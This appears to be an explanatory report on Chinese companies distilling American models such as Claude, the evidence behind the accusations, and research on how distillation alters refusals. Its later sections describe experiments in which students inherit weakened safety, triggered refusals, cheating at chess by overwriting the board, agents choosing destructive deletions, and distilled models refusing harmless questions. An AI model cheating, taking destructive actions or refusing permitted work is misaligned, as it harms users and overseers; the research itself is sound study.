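The Jamestown Foundation has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems that use DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security. If DeepSeek trained those models partly on Claude's or GPT's answers, some American capability has reached the Chinese military indirectly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

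A person whom Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military loaded surveillance footage of one individual into what seemed to be Kimi and asked whether that individual was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot relayed the request to Claude. Anthropic does not say whether Claude complied. Because the request came through a reseller's account, Anthropic could not have recognised the user from the account details.

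Reuters' later review covered more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried the review on 17 November, describes a practice that has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industry. In a typical early project, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in April 2025 to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem,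 then trained a smaller model on them.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to Chinese teams because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a difficult question, then reuse it in training as often as they like. These papers are good evidence that the practice is common, because the people who did the work published them. They don't support the numbers in Anthropic's reports, because 10,750 examples are far fewer than 151 million exchanges.

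### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata (information attached to a request other than its text) and signs of shared infrastructure, and that industry partners had seen some of the same actors. The metadata led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. This is much better evidence than a student model that sounds like Claude, because text written by Claude is common on the internet and could enter anyone's training data by accident.

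Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims. SCSP, which favours a firm American response, calls Anthropic's counts unverified allegations and warns that a customer of a transfer station, or reseller, is not necessarily distilling. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying the reseller is not enough to attribute an account to one company.

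The counts also do not measure how much training data anyone obtained. Z.ai sent over three million requests in ten days, most of them to clean reasoning traces it had already collected, so one useful example could account for several exchanges. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's totals may include requests they relayed only to serve customers. The counts cover different periods, some of which overlap. Alibaba's count of 151 million exchanges covers most of the period that Anthropic had described to the senators in June, so the two figures should not be added.

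Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to accuse Chinese rivals, and both support export controls. In its February report, Anthropic argued for the controls on the grounds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. In the June letter about Alibaba, it asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so AI companies could share information about distillation, according to RANE's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (2026). The argument about chips is only partly convincing, because training a student model takes chips but sending questions to Claude takes very few, and Anthropic itself stresses that distillation costs a fraction of what independent development does.

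Despite these doubts, there is strong evidence that several Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a large scale. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have separately reported similar collection, and the September report is more credible because it includes details that embarrass Anthropic, such as a flaw in its method of hiding reasoning. The evidence is weaker on exactly how much the companies collected and which models they trained with it.

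The joint advisory is least reliable on that last point. The three agencies list twelve American models from which DeepSeek drew material "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models did not yet exist:

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | Before V3 and R1 |
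| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not used either name.

DeepSeek released updated versions of both models later in 2025, and the agencies may have combined several versions under two names. An update to R1 in May could have drawn on Claude 3.7, and later versions of V3 could have drawn on GPT-5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the end of the period the agencies give. The list therefore cannot support the claim that DeepSeek built the original R1 by distilling these models. The public evidence for that claim is still what Microsoft saw in 2024 and what Sacks and OpenAI have said.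 Oddly, the list of Moonshot's sources includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

The claim about Kimi K3 also needs care, because Fable 5 was unavailable for part of June. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, the Commerce Department took the unusual step on 12 June of ordering Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Moonshot would therefore have had to collect Fable's answers before 12 June or after 30 June, in the three weeks before Kratsios spoke. That is enough time, given that Z.ai sent over three million requests to Claude in ten days.

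The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September account gives this claim little support. Anthropic says that in its ten-day example, the great majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus models, and it mentions no collection from Fable by Moonshot. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up. The White House may have unpublished evidence, but it is unclear how much of Kimi K3, if any, came from Fable. Moonshot denied the accusation in July and credited its own innovations.

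### Chinese replies and the share of progress due to distillation

China's government rejects the accusations as American "hegemonism" in AI and says American companies do the same thing. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue privately with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Reuters found no government document that instructs companies to distil American models, though Beijing encourages distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

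State media presented the charge against Alibaba as an attempt to hold China back. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused in September.

The analysis from Fudan University makes a fuller case, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built two well-known early models, Alpaca and Vicuna, from the outputs of OpenAI's models or conversations with them. It adds that Anthropic, which complains of theft, agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. It also cites Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor did not mention this at first, and a developer discovered it from an internal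 model name.

Alpaca and Vicuna are fair comparisons, because Americans trained them on a competitor's output, though on a far smaller scale. Cursor's case is different, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic forbids companies from using Claude's answers to train competing models without permission. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic is in a position to complain, but it is not evidence about whether anyone distilled Claude.

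The more important dispute is over how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, data from the teacher models may largely determine how Chinese models behave, including when they refuse. If a modest share does, a model's safety depends mainly on what its developer did. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

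Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, took a similar view in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, given to the House's China committee in April. He called the distillation campaigns serious and wanted them stopped, but argued that distillation can improve a model only so far. He attributed China's closeness to the frontier to efficient design, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Chinese developers have made many of their efficiency gains in public. For example, DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates each word to the others) that needs less computing and memory, and Z.ai has adopted it.

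The Fudan analysts likewise stress architecture and efficiency, which a developer cannot learn from another model's answers. This is a good argument against the view that Chinese models are simply copies, but a weaker one against the narrower claim that distillation supplied much of their skill at reasoning and programming, because a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on Claude's answers. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant improvements in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

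SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests, shows American models about 26 points ahead of Chinese models in September 2023 and only about 3 points ahead when R1 came out in January 2025. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The gap therefore narrowed most sharply before the large campaigns that Anthropic has described. This is evidence against treating the campaigns of 2026 as the main reason for China's advance, but it doesn't prove that Chinese developers caught up unaided, because they may have distilled earlier models without this being recorded.

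## How training on another model's answers affects refusals

Nobody has published a count of the refusals in the material that Chinese companies collected from Claude. Laboratory experiments are more informative because researchers know what the student model was trained on and can test it before and after training. Most of these experiments use open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, so they are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

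### How a distiller trains a student

A distiller first chooses prompts. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) took 48,000 questions from public medical collections, sent them to the medical model Meditron-7B, which they accessed only through an API, and saved its answers.

Next, the distiller chooses which answers to keep. Jahan and Sun kept 25,000 pairs of questions and answers at random. A distiller who collects code can instead run each program and discard those that fail, and one who collects mathematics can check the final results. The distiller then trains the student on whatever remains. Jahan and Sun's student was Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights. They froze those weights and trained a small set of added ones, a common shortcut called LoRA. The copy cost them about $12.

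Training adjusts the student to make a number called the loss as small as possible. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Call the prompt x, the tokens of the teacher's answer y₁, y₂ and so on, and the student's probabilities q. The loss for training on sampled answers is:

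L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is a sum over the tokens in the answer. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the student towards the exact words the teacher wrote.

Someone who can see the teacher's own probabilities, p, can train the student to match them instead:

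L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · log [ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position.

A teacher model's output probabilities carry more information about its refusals than its sampled text does. If a teacher would begin its answer to some prompt with "Here" 97% of the time and "Sorry" 3% of the time, one sampled answer will almost certainly start with "Here", and a student trained on that answer gets no sign that the teacher might have refused. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns from the 3% chance of "Sorry" every time it trains on that prompt.

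An API normally returns only the finished text. The full probabilities could run to 100,000 numbers or more for each token, and a company that fears copying has good reason to withhold them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had to train on sampled answers because OpenAI does not release the probabilities of their teacher, o1-mini. The Chinese companies collected text from Claude, so experiments on sampled answers are the closest match to what they did. A company can match probabilities if it distils its own model or one whose weights it has downloaded.

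### Prompts that the distiller never sends

Both kinds of loss cover only the prompts in the collection. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation in general as a search for the student S that minimises:

the average, over prompts x in D, of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

T is the teacher, D is the collection of prompts, φ is whatever the distiller observes (such as the text of an answer) and d measures the difference between two observations. If D contains no prompt about nerve agents, no term in the average depends on how the student would answer one. Two students that write identical code have the same loss even if one refuses to help with a nerve agent and the other gives instructions, so the training does not favour the safer student.

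Wang concludes that a student can match its teacher's test scores without matching its refusals. It may also keep the wording of refusals but lose the resistance to jailbreaks, or draw the line between harmless and harmful requests in a different place. This limits what a good score can prove, but it doesn't mean that refusals will disappear. A student that refused before distillation may still refuse afterwards. Its behaviour on prompts missing from the distillation data depends on its original weights and on the side effects of changing them, since the same weights produce both the code and the refusals.

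A large collection of answers might hold few refusals. Suppose a company sends 3.4 million coding prompts, the number of exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Moonshot. If 1 in 10,000 draws a refusal, the data would hold 340 refusals. If a refusal runs to 50 tokens and a solution to 1,000, refusals make up about five of every million tokens the student learns from. The refusal rate and token lengths here are invented for illustration. A filter that keeps only programs that pass their tests would remove all 340, because a refusal contains no program to run. Without the filter, the refusals would still mostly concern topics like malware, and the student would learn little from them about declining to discuss a biological virus or a bomb.

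A student model can learn some hidden behaviour from a teacher even when the training prompts never trigger it, but this happens much more easily when the student matches the teacher's probabilities than when it learns from the teacher's text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. They then distilled each teacher into two students, using ordinary instructions from the public Dolly dataset and no examples of the triggered refusal. Students that learned from sampled text refused 1.12% of triggered prompts on average, barely more than the 0.75% before training. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities refused 57.5% on average, with individual results ranging from 19% to 85.5%.

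These figures are for the most effective of four triggers, a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many". Because these words also appear in ordinary instructions, they may have slightly raised the teacher's probability of refusing even when the full trigger was absent. The increase may have been large enough for a student to learn from the teacher's probabilities but too small to change the sampled text.

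Knowledge passed to students more easily than the triggered refusal did. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on school science questions, then trained students on those teachers' sampled answers to unrelated instructions from Dolly. The smallest student rose from 50% to 57% on science questions that the teacher had not trained on, while a similar student with an untrained teacher scored 49%. Two students from Google's Gemma family improved by less than one point, so the effect is far from universal. The triggered refusal is also artificial, since it consists of one sentence given in response to one cue, whereas developers teach real refusals with many varied examples. But harmless prompts will seldom or never elicit either kind of refusal, and that is the similarity that matters here.

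### Distilling on harmless tasks

Jahan and Sun tested their medical student model on 50 handwritten requests for dangerous or unethical help, such as how to forge a medical licence. A classifier rated 86% of the student's answers unsafe, against 66% for the teacher and 46% for Llama 3 before the training. On 5,000 machine-written prompts, the rates were closer, at 65%, 49% and 48% respectively. The student became less safe than both models it came from, although it had trained only on harmless medical questions. Most of the decline in safety came early, as a version trained on only 5,000 answers already responded unsafely to 76% of the handwritten requests.

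It is much less certain that the teacher was the cause. Establishing that would require a second student trained on similar medical answers written by people. The student's answers resembled the original Llama's more than Meditron's, so calling it a copy of Meditron overstates the resemblance. Meditron was also a poor example of safe behavior, and the measurements of it are hard to reconcile. By one count it declined 86% of the handwritten requests, but the classifier rated 66% of its responses unsafe.

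In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without a teacher model. The students were small chat models from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families that already refused most harmful requests. Some students trained only on harmless instructions and reference answers from the Dolly dataset. Others trained on the same data with a larger model from their own family as the teacher, and half of their loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities.

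The experiment also varied the prompt template used in training. Some students trained with a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and others trained on plain text without markers. Budathoki and colleagues tested every student with the chat template, the format in which people normally use chat models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

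| Student and test | Before training | No teacher, plain text | No teacher, chat template | Teacher, plain text | Teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 12.2 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 20.4 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 28.7 | 53.2 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
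| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 35.2 | 41.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

With the chat template, all three distilled students became less safe on both tests. But Qwen lost slightly more safety when trained without a teacher than with one, and so did Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Only Llama's HarmBench results point clearly to extra harm from the teacher. Gemma's HarmBench results differ in direction between the chat template and plain text. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on harmless material, which can weaken refusals even when no other model is involved.

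A plausible reason is that nearly every example in such material shows a request followed by a helpful answer, so training on examples in the chat format overwrites the student's behavior in the same format where it learned to refuse. Budathoki and colleagues found some support for this inside the models. Distilling with the chat template shifted the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and made the students worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while distilling with plain text left both largely intact.

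The paper attributes the loss of refusals mainly to the student's chat template, but its results suggest that the damage comes from using the template for both student and teacher. Gemma complied with 18% of the requests in SORRY-Bench when only the student used the template, 17% when only the teacher did, and 51% when both did. Llama's score for following ordinary instructions rose from 20 to 29 with the chat template but only to 25 with plain text, so a developer who looks only at usefulness would choose the chat template, even though it does more harm to refusals.

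### DeepSeek's distilled models and other reasoning models

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had full control over what went into the data.

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom compared the six distilled models with Qwen's and Meta's own chat versions of the same models. On risky questions in Chinese, the average refusal rate was 60.7% for the original chat models and 59.4% for the distilled ones. The share of responses that gave responsible guidance fell from 55.6% to 50.7%, and the share that were harmful fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. A model can refuse less often and still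 give fewer harmful answers if it answers risky questions vaguely or harmlessly.

Harmful answers became less common on average after distillation, but not in every model. Models that started out badly tended to improve. The smallest, a specialist in mathematics, went from 15.8% harmful answers to 7.1% and accounts for more than half of the net improvement. The Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights gave no harmful answers before distillation, but gave 1.3% and 0.9% afterward.

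Zhang, Lei and colleagues treat the chat versions as the models "before distillation", but DeepSeek's own model list gives the plain pretrained versions as the starting point for all except the largest. If so, five of the students had little refusal training to lose, and their refusal rates of 59% to 63% probably came largely from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. That would mean refusals can carry over through distillation when the examples include them. The test questions concerned discrimination and what the test calls violations of values, such as inciting separatism, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models would help with weapons or hacking.

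Zhang, Lei and colleagues then trained the distilled models further on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety material with step-by-step reasoning. Refusals rose to 66.9%, responsible guidance rose to 65.9% and harmful answers fell to 1.6%, all better results than the original chat models achieved. Scores on a programming test fell by 0.3% to 4.1%. A developer who wants these refusals can add them after distillation with a small fraction of the original effort.

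Refusal is only one part of safe behaviour, and distillation can improve some parts while worsening others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary chat models of the same size and family. It groups the reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model.

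The distilled group scored 20.3% on toxic language, close to the chat models' 17.7%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 31.4%, and fine-tuning on traces to 41.9%. Distilled models were better at protecting personal data. When a prompt contained people's private details and examples of giving such details away, the distilled models leaked information in 49.7% of cases and the chat models in 96.5%. But the share of answers containing stereotypes rose from 4.9% to 10.5%.

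Distilled models seem to refuse the wrong requests. On a set of harmful prompts, 20% of attacks failed against distilled models, compared with 80% against chat models. Yet distilled models refused 32% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, which chat models almost never did. They were also more likely to answer questions about events after their training data ended, when they should have admitted ignorance. Counting refusals alone would miss this, because a model can refuse more often overall and still help with the requests that are most important to refuse.

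The groups overlap in training method. The s1.1 models, which Kini and colleagues class as fine-tuned, learned from reasoning traces that R1 wrote, so they are also distilled models. DeepScaleR, in the reinforcement learning group, started as one of DeepSeek's distilled models. The fine-tuned group's much higher toxicity therefore can't be evidence that distillation does less harm. The difference may come from the choice and amount of training data, or from the small number of models in each group.

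Kini and colleagues suggest that safety declines as a model drifts from its original behaviour, with drift measured by KL divergence. They present drift as a warning sign, not as proof of a cause, and it is only loosely related to safety. On neutral prompts that test for toxic language, a small distilled model had a KL divergence of 357, slightly higher than the 346 of a comparable model from the reinforcement learning group, but the distilled group had much lower toxicity.

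### Collecting refusals on purpose

A distiller who wanted a safe student could send harmful prompts to the teacher model and train the student on the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this to make models safer in languages other than English. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on its replies. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

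All three students gave more unsafe answers after training, although Llama's increase was small enough to be chance. The team suspected that the teacher's more careful replies were the cause. Another model classed 57% of these replies as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning safe answers on subjects close to something harmful, such as discussions of controversial history and replies to risky role-play. When the team trained the students again on simple refusals alone, two became safer than they were originally. For o1-mini itself, 3.1% of answers were unsafe.

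| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's replies | After simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Borderline replies probably do harm because they show the student a suspicious prompt followed by a full answer. The teacher may have weighed what it could safely say, but its reply doesn't contain that judgement, so a small student may learn only to answer such prompts. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because removing the borderline replies also shrank the data. A better test would compare this with removing the same number of replies at random. Even without the borderline replies, Gemma, the smallest student, ended up more than twice as unsafe as it began.

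The training also weakened the students' other abilities. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 63% after training on all the replies, and it was no better after training on simple refusals. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became one to eight percentage points less safe after training on the full set, so the problem is not confined to the smallest models.

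A student might do better if it also learned the reasons for refusing. OpenAI proposed such a method, called deliberative alignment, and Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied it as a form of distillation in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They gave a reasoning model a prompt and a written safety policy, and it produced a reasoning trace and a response. A second model filtered out unsafe responses. The student then trained on the prompts, traces and responses without the policy, so that it would learn to apply the rules from memory.

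Across seven teacher models and six student models, a safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses than smaller ones, but some were worse at making their students safer. Students also remained inconsistent. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that got an unsafe answer on the first attempt got mostly safe answers overall.

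Pathmanathan and Huang found that the student's unsafe answers tended to be closer than its safe ones to what it would have written before distillation, as measured by the KL divergence between the trained student and its original version. The student had learned to reason about safety but sometimes reverted to its old behavior. Choosing whichever of eight answers least resembled the original model's internal state reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. That reduction came from selecting answers after training, not from the distillation itself.

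Refusals transfer more readily when the distiller has access to the teacher's internals. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a teacher from a copy of the student by altering the copy's internal activity, adding a pattern associated with refusal. The altered copy refused everything, including harmless requests. The student then wrote its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for only 50 tokens typical of refusals.

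Averaged over seven safety tests, the rate of successful attacks fell from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3 4B and from 4.6% to 1.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. General ability barely changed. Two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four student models already refused most of these requests, so the experiment shows that existing refusals are easy to strengthen, but not that they are easy to create in a model that has none.

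Nobody outside Anthropic could use Claude as the teacher in this way, because the method needs the teacher's weights. But a company that has distilled Claude's coding skills has the student's weights and could apply the method to the student afterwards. A hundred harmful prompts would add very little to the millions of coding exchanges already used. So when a distilled model refuses too little, its developer's priorities are at least as likely to be the reason as any technical obstacle.

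### Knowledge that the teacher withholds

Distillation can also protect against misuse, because a student model can't learn a dangerous fact from answers that never contain it. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), using harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. One small model learned English and Korean, with Korean as the stand-in. Another learned arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the stand-ins.

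The team first applied unlearning, which trains a model to suppress its ability in a chosen subject. A little fine-tuning on the subject usually brings the ability back. The team then distilled each suppressed model into a new student that started with random weights. The students learned the permitted skills but not the suppressed ones. When the team tried to restore the missing ability with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, the students regained it much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the subject.

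The protection largely vanished when the student already had the knowledge, because matching the teacher's outputs hid that knowledge in the student's weights without removing it. Lee and colleagues took the original model, which knew English and Korean, and trained it to match the probabilities of a model that had only seen English, until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. They then fine-tuned both on Korean. The original model recovered the language quickly, while the English-only model had to learn it from the beginning. The arithmetic models behaved the same way.

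A Chinese developer who distils Claude normally starts with a student model that has already been pretrained. If the pretraining text included research on toxins or viruses, the student has absorbed some of it. The absence of these subjects from Claude's answers does not remove that knowledge. If the collected answers included refusals, the student might learn to decline such questions, but it would still have the knowledge.

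Removing that knowledge takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues partly scrambled a model's weights with random noise, then repaired the model by distillation from the suppressed version. The more noise they added, the longer the suppressed ability took to return, and the more computing the repair required. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computing. On a more realistic test, with a two-billion-weight Gemma model and questions related to biological weapons and hacking, a milder version slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly five points. A developer short of chips would have to use much of the computing that distillation had saved.

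Withholding information works best when it is missing from both the student's pretraining text and every other teacher the distiller can reach. A single cautious company cannot ensure this, as Z.ai showed when it switched from Fable 5 to a less protected American model.

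## Traits that pass through apparently harmless training data

A distiller cannot fully control what the student learns by choosing which answers to keep. A student can take on a teacher's preference or bad habit from data that never mentions it, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

In Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher had a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation) saying that it loved owls. The team asked it to continue short lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. The student was a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt. After fine-tuning on the lists, it too came to prefer owls. The team got similar results with computer code and reasoning traces, and with teachers they had trained to behave badly. But *Beyond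 Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues' mathematical explanation relies on the shared starting point. A simplified version goes as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and some extra training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On a given prompt, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. A student that trains to shrink the squared difference between its output and the teacher's takes a first step of

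s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Multiplying the step by d shows whether the two point the same way:

s · d = η |J d|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, at right angles to that direction. This holds whatever the prompt is about, as long as the extra training changed the teacher's output on that prompt at least slightly. If the two models had started with different weights, each would have a different J and the guarantee would no longer hold.

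The argument covers only one small step. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. However, Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with fine-tuned teachers.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the pull lasts beyond the first step. Their small network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit, it read 55% of them correctly on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. The pull towards reading digits was tiny but positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora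 removed it from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism for language models. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity, for example towards talking about cats. Blank and colleagues measured how a cat-loving system prompt shifted the teacher's activity on average and how training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's, and found that the two shifts were closely aligned. Removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and undoing it in the trained student removed more than half the cat-related behaviour.

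This account helps to predict which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred best were generally those whose steering vectors changed the model's answers most. The vectors for four animals had no effect on the answers, and none of those preferences transferred. The account may also explain why the models' origins matter. A steering vector for cats slightly changes the numbers a model writes, but the change differs between models. When Blank and colleagues added such vectors to OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it became worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written with the same preferences. Training on Qwen's numbers would therefore not push OLMo towards the preference.

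Models can pass on skills too, so a single vector probably isn't the whole explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then trained a fresh copy on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The copy's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, while the best steering vector they could find reached 49%. On counts higher than those in the training data, the copy still got 11% right, but the vector failed completely.

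### Unsafe behaviour

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much a student model inherits its teacher's reduced tendency to refuse requests. They made two small chat models refuse less by subtracting a steering vector associated with refusal at several strengths. Each modified model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe response.

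| Strength of weakening | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Qwen's students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. When the teacher's safety was weakened most, its student's compliance rate was 54 points higher than that of the unweakened teacher's student, or 61% of the teacher's own 88-point rise. Llama's students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly every request, at which point their compliance rate rose by a quarter to a third as much as the teacher's.

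Harmless fine-tuning alone can't explain these results, because the students of unweakened teachers trained on the same prompts and stayed almost as safe as before. But König and colleagues did not test teachers steered in a random direction, so some of the damage may come from distorted text in general.

Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen model to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. They then trained fresh copies to match the steered model's probabilities on number lists. These copies cheated or tried to in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model and no more than 7% for copies trained on numbers from randomly steered models.

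Unsafe behavior can also pass between AI agents, which act through software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks in which deleting a file, record or account was the right response. This model then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports. The researchers filtered out every plan with a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe" and trained fresh copies of Llama on the rest. On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had unusual logins, these copies chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama model.

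That average covers three training runs with very different results (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%). Some of the increase came from the style of the plans, which were short and taught the students to act at once. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%.

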